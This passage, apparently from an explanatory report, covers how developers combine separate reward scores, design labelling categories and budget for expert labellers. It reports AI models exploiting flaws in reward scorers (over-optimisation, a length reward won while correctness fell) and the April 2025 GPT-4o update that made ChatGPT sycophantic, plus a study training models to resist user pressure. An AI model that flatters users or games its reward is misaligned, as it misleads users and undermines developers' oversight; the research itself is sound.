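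Developers can also mix these rules. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, train a model to give emotional support in conversations that include images. They score its understanding of the image, the user's emotion and the user's situation, as well as its support strategy and final reply:

reward = average of the three understanding scores × strategy × reply quality

In an invented example, one reply scores 0.9 for all three kinds of understanding but 0.2 for strategy and 0.4 for quality, while another scores 0.5 on everything. The first reply, which is perceptive but unhelpful, has the higher plain average (0.66 to 0.50), but the formula gives it the lower score (0.07 to 0.13). Ren and colleagues chose not to multiply all five scores because noise in any one of them would then affect the whole reward too much. Removing the gates made five of six automatic measures worse, most of them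 only slightly. The researchers call their rule a design choice, since putting scores on the same range doesn't make them mean the same thing.

### Why the spread of each score matters

The weights in a sum can be misleading, because a score that varies more has more influence on the total. Suppose helpfulness and accuracy scores are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. With equal weights, helpfulness accounts for 97% of the variance in the total. Such gaps arise easily. For example, NVIDIA's rating-based and preference-based reward models had very different score ranges.

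Developers can correct for this by normalising, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does so only after adding up each answer's rewards, normalising the totals within a group of answers to the same prompt. The normalised total, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order loses information. Its method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. The table compares the two orders for two answers and two yes-or-no rewards.

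| Rewards earned by one answer | Rewards earned by the other | Advantages when normalising the total | Advantages when normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | One | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither | Both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| One | Both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

In the middle row, the totals are 0 and 2. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so the better answer gets an advantage of 1/1.41 = 0.71. It would get the same advantage if it had earned only one reward. GDPO gives it 0.71 for each reward, or 1.41 in all, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch to keep them in a stable range.

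Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can separate answers with equal totals, but their example doesn't work with equal weights. If two answers earn only the correctness reward and a third earns only the format reward, the normalised rewards cancel, so all three answers get an advantage of zero.

Normalising each reward also changes its effective weight. In a group of four, an answer gets an advantage of 1.5 for meeting a standard that the other three miss, but only 0.5 for meeting one that two others also meet. The weights therefore shift as the model improves. Normalising can also magnify tiny differences, so that accuracy scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1.

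GDPO still did better in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with GDPO had 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted output.

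*Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO to train a model that turns recorded notes into editable music code. One reward measures whether the code reproduces the music, and the other measures whether people could easily read it. Rewarding only accurate reproduction could lead the model to list every note, producing correct code that is nearly useless for editing. If the code fails to run, a penalty replaces both rewards, so broken code gets no credit for being readable.

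### When separate optimisation loses little

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that sets an upper limit on how much can be lost by applying GRPO to each reward separately instead of to the total. The limit is low when there are few rewards, when they vary independently, and when training samples many answers per prompt. It also falls when normalising the rewards separately gives nearly the same advantages as normalising the total.

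The theorem assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the training objective changes smoothly with the model's parameters. It also assumes that training estimates the direction of improvement correctly on average, with limited noise, and that the model can make only a limited number of nested tool calls. Adams and colleagues measure the loss against the weighted total, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the weights are right or the scores accurate.

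In the simulation, separate optimisation achieved 83% of what joint optimisation achieved when two rewards conflicted, 94% when they were unrelated and 99.8% when they were strongly aligned. This suggests that separate optimisation falls furthest short on conflicting qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, which developers most want to score separately.

However, the simulation doesn't fit the theorem well. In one term of the theorem, agreement between rewards has the same weight as conflict, yet the simulated loss fell steadily as agreement grew. Adams and colleagues also report alignment values of up to 0.9, although their formula can't exceed 0.5 because it divides the covariance between rewards by the variance of the total, which includes that covariance twice. They may have reported ordinary correlations instead. The theorem is therefore more useful as a rough guide than as a guarantee.

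### How training finds the weakest score

Lambert describes reinforcement learning as an optimiser strong enough to extract every available increase in reward, including those that come from flaws in the scorer. The result is called over-optimisation. One example is the rubric-trained models whose scores rose as their answers got worse.

When scores are added together, the least reliable one can do the most damage. Suppose a total adds two scores, each equal to an answer's true quality on one attribute plus an error. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 on both attributes, while the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the reliable score and 2 for the unreliable one. If the qualities and errors are independent and normally distributed, an answer with a total 5 points above the mean gets, on average, 0.8 of those points from each true quality, 0.2 from the reliable score's error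 and 3.2 from the unreliable score's error. Selecting answers with high totals therefore mostly selects answers that the unreliable scorer overrates.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how researchers study this without paying for human judgements at every stage. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people, and a smaller one is trained on its labels. As training raises the score given by the smaller model, the gold score typically rises for a while and then often falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

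A score that is much easier to raise than the others can cause problems even if it is perfectly accurate. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for solving maths problems and for keeping their answers under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of answers that were too long. Only cutting it to 0.25 clearly raised that share.

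Gating the length reward, so that the model could earn it only for correct answers, worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a hard competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed far below the 85.6% before training.

Language-based scores have less obvious flaws. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. All five scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. An older model gave long answers higher scores, but several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

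Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, they compared the model's internal activations on hedged and direct answers, found the average difference, and removed activity along that direction. The same method reduced biases about length and answer order without significantly harming accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't fix sycophancy or a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models.

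Adding up the scores partly cancels their independent errors, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as being too high for confident answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare account of such a failure in a widely used product. OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published behaviour guidelines and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

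Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy.

A signal can lose influence this way even if nobody changes it. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, but with weights of 60% and 40%, it trails by 0.2. OpenAI doesn't give its weights or say what the primary signal measured. It calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no test in which it removed only the user ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the problem.

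OpenAI missed the problem before launch because none of its checks measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but users' approval can't easily expose a model that has learned to please them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when user metrics look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to experts' impressions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to refine its training techniques.

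These measures make it more likely that OpenAI will notice a bad combination of rewards, but they don't settle how much user ratings should count. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe said it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

### A sycophancy reward with five terms

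Another approach is to reward the model directly for resisting sycophancy. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, did this with 800 sets of prompts on maths, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each question came with one of two opposing pieces of evidence, and the user claimed authority and pushed a particular answer. The model was supposed to follow the evidence whatever the user claimed.

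For each piece of evidence, the researchers recorded a baseline answer given without pressure. A small language model then estimated the probability e that the baseline implies the new answer and the probability c that the baseline contradicts it.

| Term | When it applies | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Always | 1 − c |
| Context fidelity | Always | e |
| Position consistency | When the evidence opposes the user | e − c |
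| Factual correctness | Maths and physics | e |
| Agreement penalty | Always, subtracted | 1 for hedging, plus the probability that the user's opinion implies the answer |

The reward is a weighted sum whose weights the researchers chose by experiment. It contains fewer than five separate measurements, because factual correctness has the same formula as context fidelity, and position consistency equals pressure resistance plus context fidelity minus 1. These two terms only change how much the other measurements count in particular cases.

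Those changes in weight still affected the results. Without position consistency, a measure of how much answers differed between opposing pieces of evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Removing pressure resistance raised the drift in answers under pressure from 0.03 to 0.15, and removing the agreement penalty raised generic agreement from 0 to 0.29. In both cases, the other measures changed little.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a test by Sharma and colleagues that uses a different kind of pressure, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. All five were still sycophantic more than half the time.

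The researchers' own measures are less convincing, because the small model that supplied the rewards also scored the results. They also left little room for improvement, since the original models already kept their position under pressure, on average, 96% of the time on factual questions and 94% on opinions. Training raised both figures to about 97%.

Training didn't reduce sycophancy about morals or about how a user frames a problem. A model can avoid these kinds of sycophancy only by challenging the user's premise, which none of the five terms rewards. Mohsin and colleagues mainly compare their models with the originals rather than with models trained on one overall sycophancy score, so the benefit of splitting the reward remains uncertain.

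### Who chooses the weights

Experiments can show what a set of weights produces, but not whether the result is worth having. Liu and colleagues' gate raised accuracy by 4.6 points but also led to more overlong answers. That trade is good for someone who needs a correct proof, but perhaps not for someone who pays by the word.

Changing the weight on one quality can also affect others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 20 training runs that emphasised a particular value and 20 that suppressed one. Average sycophancy was higher than the neutral model's in 19 of the runs that emphasised a value and lower in all 20 that suppressed one. The results for most individual values were too uncertain to distinguish from the neutral model's, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. Giving more weight to an apparently harmless value may therefore also make a model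 more sycophantic.

A project's researchers usually choose the weights, as Wu and colleagues did, and any cut-offs, as Meta did for Llama 2. Fitting the weights to preferences, as ArmoRM does, leaves the choice to labellers collectively, so any taste they have for flattery can affect the weights. Using thumbs-up data gives some of that influence to the users who rate answers. OpenAI accepts responsibility for interpreting such feedback, and it publishes the principles its models should follow. Its account of the GPT-4o update gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of one principle the company would give up for another.

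## What changes in data collection and labeller training

Labellers have to supply separate scores before a developer can weight them. Converting a pipeline built for holistic preferences changes what labellers see, who does the labelling and what data the developer stores. The early steps matter most, because the developer can't recover a distinction from a finished dataset if nobody asked labellers to make it.

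### How machine translation made the change

Machine translation researchers have made a similar change, but to rank systems rather than train them. The field's main annual competition, run by the Conference on Machine Translation, long relied on direct assessment, in which raters give each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators instead mark each error, assign it to a category such as mistranslation or awkward style, and grade its severity. A widely used version deducts one point for most minor errors and five for most major ones.

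In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators use MQM to re-evaluate leading systems from the 2020 competition. The ranking changed substantially. Crowd-workers had scored some systems as highly as human translators, but the professionals scored the human translations clearly higher.

Some of this change came from using professionals rather than from the method. Their simple overall scores also came closer to the MQM ranking than the crowd-workers' scores did. A developer who splits a judgement and hires more skilled labellers at the same time should therefore test each change separately.

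MQM is slow, and it needs experts who are scarce in many languages. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter method in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without naming its type, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. In a test on 12 systems and one human translation, this was faster than MQM, about as reliable, and didn't require MQM specialists. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, then had software suggest errors in advance, which cut the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31 with similar quality.

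A competition only has to rank systems, so it doesn't need error types. A developer who wants a separate accuracy score has to keep error types, but can drop any distinction that training won't use.

### Choosing and piloting the categories

The first step is to choose the categories, and one way is to let labellers name their own. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using videos of a robot moving toast onto a plate. Labellers watched two attempts side by side, typed the qualities they cared about and said which attempt was better on each. They made about 1,477 comparisons on 295 pairs, using 41 names for the qualities. Different names can mean the same thing, as "fast" and "efficient" do, and the researchers used only five qualities to train the robot. For their other three real-robot tasks, they chose the qualities in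 advance.

Across these experiments, labellers produced each label about 1.85 times as fast as a single overall preference, because they could answer several questions after one viewing. At five labels per pair, each pair still took about 2.7 times as long. On the toast task, the robot trained on these labels succeeded in 70% of 20 attempts. A robot trained on about the same number of overall preferences succeeded in 10%, even though labellers had to watch five times as many pairs to provide them.

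Next, several labellers pilot the draft categories on the same small batch. If a category is missing, labellers will often prefer an answer that scores no better in any of the existing ones. If two categories overlap, their scores will nearly always move together, although a halo effect can produce the same pattern.

A pilot can also reveal a category that hardly varies. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for model judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. Labellers also rated each successful run for alignment, meaning whether the agent kept to what the user wanted. Of 439 runs, 380 got full marks and 59 half. The researchers had removed the only run that scored zero because they considered it a safety concern. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn little about serious violations, so a developer who cares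 about such violations has to seek out bad examples, as Meta did with prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers.

Categories can also go out of date. When Torne and colleagues trained a robot to fold shorts, labellers first judged mainly whether each fold happened. As the robot improved, they paid more attention to wrinkles and final alignment. A team can detect such changes by repeating the pilot with each new version of the model.

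### Writing guidance and rebuilding the interface

Guidance needs borderline examples as well as definitions, because labellers rarely disagree about clear cases. Under Sun and colleagues' guidance, an agent gets half marks for alignment if it briefly archives an email but restores it before the end. It gets zero if it deletes an email that the user only asked it to read, even if the task succeeds. Needless scrolling counts against efficiency rather than alignment. An agent that answers a question correctly without checking the answer on the device fails the task. Labellers would be unlikely to apply such a strict rule consistently unless someone wrote it down.

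Poor guidance can let one fault fit two categories. If an answer says that cooked rice keeps "for a while", one labeller may call this inaccurate and another incomplete. The problem shows up when labellers agree that an answer has a fault but put that fault in different categories. The remedy is to choose one category and add the case to the guidance.

The labelling interface has to collect judgements that people can make directly. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models for robots, compared four ways of labelling progress through a task. Twelve people labelled 100 recordings, and two reviewers checked whether each set of labels followed the instructions.

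| What labellers provided | Accepted without revision | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Periods of clumsy or failed action | 90% | 1.4 |
| The point where each subtask ends | 96% | 1.1 |
| Both subtasks and periods of poor action | 90% | 1.5 |

Marking both kinds of event took only 0.4 minutes longer than marking subtasks alone, and much less time than choosing numbers. A formula then calculated the progress scores. If a robot has finished six of nine subtasks and drops a screw during the seventh, its score falls back to 6/9 and rises again when the robot recovers.

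This spares labellers a difficult judgement but leaves part of it to the researchers, who decided, for example, that smooth action should add progress 20 times as fast as clumsy action. The acceptance rates measure whether labellers followed the instructions, not whether the labels were right. Better evidence comes from RoboMeter, an existing reward model that the researchers trained once with its original progress targets and once with the new ones. On an assembly task, it ranked good execution above poor execution 84% of the time with the new targets and 64% with the originals, though the test included only 12 examples of poor execution.

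Developers can still show labellers two answers and ask which is better on each attribute. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested attribute-level comparisons on 150 Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Five experts for each of three types of painting rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on those qualities. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from ratings (0.697), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

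The experts made 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when the numbers were equal. They also cite a study of machine translation in which annotators agreed more when they worked on two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time. To give the comparisons a fixed scale, the researchers used ratings on which the experts closely agreed. A developer could do the same by asking for comparisons on each attribute and adding ratings for a smaller set of answers.

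A badly designed interface encourages labellers to answer without thinking carefully. Teams can look for signs of this by logging the time spent on each question and checking whether labellers give the same score in every row, or spend no longer on long answers than on short ones.

### Recruiting for each kind of judgement

Separate judgements can require different skills. A developer may need a doctor to check a dose but not to judge whether an answer is polite. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) proposes a theory of how to divide such work between people and models. Its examples include finding names in a text and linking words that refer to the same person.

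One way to estimate the effort of an annotation task is as a weighted sum of four quantities: how much the annotator has to read, how many categories they have to keep in mind, how many different annotations are possible, and how many new items they have to find. Dividing a task can greatly reduce the number of possible annotations. A passage of 100 words contains 5,050 possible spans, since a span can start at any word and end at that word or any later one. If annotators only have to click on a word inside each name, they choose among 100 positions, and someone else can set the boundaries.

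In the researchers' earlier experiments, people found the relevant mentions almost twice as fast as they could both find and link them. Models could learn to set the boundaries of marked terms from 100 to 200 example sentences. The same division might suit error marking, with a person clicking on each false claim and a model highlighting the rest of it. This division would also avoid the disagreement over exact boundaries that Wu and colleagues found among their labellers.

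Gandhi and Strubell recommend having the strongest annotator find the items, because any item missed at this step is also missing from the later ones. For each other step, a team tests every available person and model on a labelled sample and picks the cheapest that meets the required standard. If the total cost still exceeds the budget, the team can train a cheaper annotator on a stronger one's work.

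Splitting a task can also produce too many questions. If a text has 20 marked spans and six possible categories for each, asking a yes-or-no question about every combination produces 120 questions. The theory predicts that the repeated reading could take more time than the simpler questions save, but the researchers haven't tested this case. Their timings cover only two tasks, both with fairly definite answers. The theory also doesn't account for ambiguity, which is often the main difficulty in judging a chatbot's answer.

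Recruiting labellers from several groups may also lower agreement. Gandhi and Strubell cite a 2011 review by Bayerl and Paul, which found that experts and non-experts agreed about equally well within their own groups, but that mixed groups agreed less. A single average can hide this, so a team should measure agreement both within and between groups. If agreement is low only between groups, they are probably reading the guidance differently.

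### Training, test items and disagreements

Labellers then need practice with feedback, followed by a test like the one for PRM800K. Sun and colleagues' six labellers were computer science students who already knew about such agents, and they tried out the applications before judging how others used them. They had to write a reason for each verdict, which discouraged snap judgements and let reviewers examine their reasoning. If labellers pass the test but disagree on real work, the test is probably too easy or covers the wrong cases.

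After training, the team mixes items with known answers into the ordinary work. Separate judgements need many more of these items, because someone who is good at spotting factual errors may be poor at judging completeness. Ten items per category are too few to distinguish a labeller who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time. The first will get eight or fewer correct in 26% of tests, and the second will get at least nine correct in 38%. With 50 items for each of five categories, the team needs 250 reliable answers before it can judge anyone's work well.

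Labellers may also learn to recognise the test items. Two signs of this are that they take longer over those items than over similar ones, and that their test scores stay high while reviewers find more mistakes in their ordinary work. Regularly replacing some of the test items makes them harder to recognise.

The OSReward project shows how much effort it can take to settle disagreements. Researchers wrote about 1,500 tasks, and colleagues screened out nearly half, many because they were ambiguous or impossible. Agents attempted the rest, and software discarded runs ruined by technical faults. Three labellers then read every screenshot, thought and action in each of the remaining 1,128 runs and judged the run independently.

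| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Three independent verdicts | Unanimous on 75% of runs |
| Joint review by two senior researchers | 282 disputed runs |
| Runs discarded for quality problems | 109 |
| Final dataset | 1,019 runs |
| Second review, for a set of hard cases | 373 runs checked, 18 verdicts corrected |

The two reviewers discussed each disputed run instead of taking a majority vote. They could also discard a run, so they didn't have to give a verdict on a task with no clear answer.

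Pairs of labellers agreed 83.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. But with only two possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least 50%, so the usual correction gives at most 0.67. Careful labellers disagreed often enough, even on a yes-or-no question, to make the review worthwhile.

The labelling and both reviews took about 800 hours, or 43 minutes for each run judged. The second review still found that about 5% of the verdicts it checked were wrong. The researchers had chosen those runs for their difficulty, so the error rate in the rest of the dataset is probably lower. But a mistake that all three labellers make never reaches the first review. A team can estimate how often this happens by sending reviewers a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

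### Changing the data format

The last step is to store the new judgements in a form that preserves what labellers meant. The record for the two answers about cooked rice might change as follows.

| Field | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | B | B |
| Accuracy | – | A: 5, B: 2 |
| Completeness | – | A: 2, B: 5 |
| Tone | – | Not asked |
| Marked errors | – | B: storage time, major |
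| Labeller | – | Number 14 |
| Guidance | – | Version 3 |

If labellers still choose which response they prefer overall, the developer can train an ordinary reward model for comparison and check whether the separate scores account for those preferences. The overall choices also remain usable if the new categories turn out to be wrong.

The data format needs different values for "no fault found", "unsure" and "not asked". If software stores all three as a blank, training may treat an answer that nobody checked as correct. The symptom would be a sudden rise in the share of faultless answers after a change to the form. Ties need their own value too. Torne and colleagues let labellers call two attempts equal on a quality but dropped those labels before training. That suits a loss function that requires a winner, but the stored data should still include ties because they show which qualities rarely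 distinguish two answers.

Storing each labeller's verdict, rather than only the majority's, makes it possible to find labellers whose standards have drifted. Recording which version of the guidance they used helps identify score changes caused by the guidance itself. If version 3 counts vague claims as accuracy problems instead of completeness problems, accuracy scores will fall even if the answers haven't changed. Having labellers judge some old items again under version 3 shows how large the effect is.

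### Working conditions

All this assumes that labellers stay long enough to learn the categories and have time to apply them. Press reports in 2026 describe companies cancelling labelling projects without notice and cutting the time allowed for each task. These accounts are good evidence of what the people involved experienced, but they don't show how common these conditions are or how they affect the labels.

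Rushing labellers probably does some harm. A labeller with less time can still pick the answer that looks better, but checking a fact takes a minimum amount of time. Hosking and colleagues' hurried labellers missed many factual errors, but no other labellers got more time on the same answers, so the study can't show how many of those misses were due to haste. Sun and colleagues' labellers worked under much better conditions, but their study had no rushed group for comparison.

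In three of the projects described earlier, by Wu, Uesato and Dai and their colleagues, between 21% and 35% of candidates passed the screening test. At those rates, a team that loses ten trained labellers has to test about 29 to 47 people to replace them, and the new labellers may read the guidance differently. A developer that restarts a cancelled project with new people should have them judge some of the old items before it combines the two sets of labels.

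Developers already have items with known answers, so they could measure the effect of time limits by randomly assigning labellers shorter or longer limits and comparing their accuracy in each category. Agreement between labellers would be a poor substitute for accuracy, because rushed labellers may make the same mistakes.

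## What separate judgements cost

A developer pays labellers for the time they take to read and check an answer, whether it then asks them for one judgement or several. The extra cost of separate judgements therefore depends mostly on how long labellers would have spent on the answer anyway.

### A simple cost model

The cost of a labelling project is roughly

total = redesign + items × labellers per item × hourly wage × (reading time + judging time) + review

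Redesign covers choosing the categories, writing the guidance, building the interface and training the labellers. It costs about the same for 1,000 items as for 100,000, where an item is whatever labellers judge together, such as a pair of answers. Reading time is the hours labellers spend reading the prompt, the answers and any source documents, and judging time is the hours they spend making and recording their decisions. Review covers quality checks and disputed labels.

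If the same person answers every question in one sitting, extra questions add judging time but no reading time. Suppose reading an item takes 300 seconds, answering each question takes 20 seconds and the wage is $90 an hour. One question then costs $8 per item, and five cost $10. If five people each answer one question, which is one remedy for the halo effect, the cost rises to $40 because all five have to read the item.

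The timings from CH-Wang and colleagues, whose labellers marked spans in long answers, give a more realistic case. Choosing the better of two answers took 419 seconds, and choosing and marking took 455. The extra 36 seconds add a hundredth of the hourly wage to the cost of each pair.

The table applies these timings to three wages. Wu and colleagues paid their labellers $16.50 an hour. The other two wages are averages for Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and grade AI models. Mercor's home page gave $90 in November 2026, and the Swedish news site Dagens PS reports $111, citing another Mercor page.

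| Hourly wage | Choice only, per pair | Choice and marks, per pair | Cost of adding marks to 100,000 pairs | Cost of adding two more labellers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16.50 | $1.92 | $2.09 | $16,500 | $417,000 |
| $90 | $10.48 | $11.38 | $90,000 | $2.3 million |
| $111 | $12.92 | $14.03 | $111,000 | $2.8 million |

This illustrative arithmetic leaves out redesign and review, and it assumes that a highly paid expert would work as fast as the labellers in the study. Even so, the number of labellers clearly affects cost far more than the marks do, since going from one labeller per pair to three costs about 25 times as much as adding marks. At $90 an hour, having a second person redo a tenth of the pairs as a quality check would cost $114,000, also more than the marks.

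The money spent on the marks could instead buy about 9% more ordinary preferences. The marks are worth collecting if they improve training more than those extra preferences would, which seems likely for long answers given CH-Wang and colleagues' results.

They also calculate that their method produces training pairs more than nine times as fast, because each labelled pair of answers yields about ten of them. But they warn against simply counting pairs, since some may teach the model less than others.

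CH-Wang and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the labelling work. Labellers could see one answer instead of two, mark only the one or two passages they feel most strongly about, or skip the reasons. Showing one answer would probably save the most time because it cuts reading, but labellers may read less carefully if they don't have to compare two answers. Skipping the reasons could save at most about 36 seconds, the time that marking added.

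### When reasons take longer than the verdict

Separate judgements can take much longer than an overall verdict when that verdict is quick. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 professional annotators to compare replies in conversations of three to five turns. The annotators chose a reply or declared a tie, then watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, assessed the replies and reached their verdict.

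The table compares these timings with those from other studies described earlier.

| Study | Separate judgements or reasons | Time for overall verdict | Time with separate judgements or reasons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Marked spans in two long answers | 419 s | 455 s | 1.1 |
| Torne and colleagues | Five qualities of two robot videos | – | – | 2.7 |
| Collins and colleagues | Eight qualities of two images, without an overall verdict | 53 s | 186 s | 3.5 |
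| He and colleagues, helpfulness | Spoken reasons | 57 s | 333 s | 5.8 |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | Spoken reasons | 56 s | 365 s | 6.5 |

At $90 an hour, the spoken reasons add about $7 to $8 per item, compared with $0.90 for the marks. A developer collecting reasons for 100,000 items would pay roughly $690,000 to $770,000 more. For the same money, the developer could add about five times the number of verdicts it already had.

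The full procedures in the first and last rows take about six to eight minutes per item. The ratios differ mainly because choosing between two short replies takes less than a minute, while choosing between two long answers based on a document takes seven.

The format matters too, since ticking reasons is quicker than explaining them aloud during a replay. The two studies differ in both length and format, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. The timings from He and colleagues also exaggerate the gap slightly, because the time spent on verdicts excludes pauses of more than 30 seconds, while each spoken recording is counted in full.

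Legal memos, research reports and treatment plans probably resemble the long answers in the span-marking study. For short chat replies and images, a developer should ask few extra questions, use tick-boxes instead of explanations, or ask for reasons on only a sample of items.

Results from He and colleagues give some support for using a sample. They gave a language model up to eight of an annotator's earlier verdicts as examples and had it predict how that person would judge a new pair. Adding the annotator's spoken reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness, where guessing would score 33%. Accuracy improved little after four examples. The examples came from a pool of 40 items per annotator, which took less than three and a half hours to explain.

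The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling and other on-screen activity. This took no extra annotator time, but adding the activity data to the verdicts made the predictions worse. None of these experiments trained a reward model, so they don't show whether reasons would improve one enough to justify the extra annotator time.

### What labellers earn

The wage in the cost model varies widely with the skill a judgement requires. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for people looking for such work, puts the average at about $31 an hour in early 2026. It lists general ranking of AI answers as entry-level work paying $12 to $25, while evaluating answers in medicine, law or finance usually pays $75 to $200. Mercor has a reason to make the work sound well paid, but ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Expert Jobs* gives a higher average for the United States, $40.50 in June 2026.

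Mercor has given different figures for its average hourly rate. In January, Fortune (2026) found an average of $86 on the company's website, along with advertised rates from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor has since claimed an average above $95 in its newsroom. Dagens PS reports that chief executive Brendan Foody told *Fast Company* the average was around $125. These averages may cover different periods or groups of workers, so the highest is a poor basis for a budget.

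Individual listings give a better idea of what a particular judgement would cost. Mercor's *Healthcare Workflow Experts (Clinical, Revenue Cycle, and Payer Systems)* offers $60 to $180 for work that includes checking whether a model's treatment plan is safe. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* offers $60 to $80 to people who complete a task and then rank five models' attempts at it. A dermatologist could earn up to $250, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported an advertised rate of $400 for civil rights attorneys.

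Much of this demand is for separate judgements. Fortune describes Mercor's contractors grading models with detailed rubrics. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody discusses why AI developers need rubrics more than raw text and why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour.

The choice of supplier can change the budget as much as the choice of expert. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared the median rates that platforms advertised for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. The medians ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The jobs may have required very different qualifications, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work were available.

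Developers also pay more than the labeller receives. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. Dagens PS puts Mercor's gross revenue in June at an annual rate of $2 billion, and Sacra's estimate for investors, *Mercor*, puts it at $3 billion by the end of October. Contractors would then receive between half and three-quarters of what clients pay, so an hour of work that pays the contractor $90 would cost the client about $120 to $180. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates.

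### Sharing work between experts and generalists

With separate questions, a developer could pay an expert to check the facts and a cheaper labeller to judge everything else, but both would have to read the answer, which reduces any saving. The invented example below uses three questions, about accuracy, tone and formatting, with an expert paid $120 an hour and a generalist paid $20.

| Item | Expert answers all three | Expert checks accuracy, generalist judges the rest |
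|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds to read, 20 per question | $12.00 | $12.56 |
| 60 seconds to read, 100 per question | $12.00 | $6.78 |

In the first row, the expert saves only 40 seconds, while the generalist spends 340 seconds reading the answer and judging it. Sharing the work saves money only if answering the questions takes long enough compared with reading the answer. For long answers, sharing is unlikely to save money, but a developer might still do it to keep the judgements apart or to free scarce experts for more items.

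### Labels made by models

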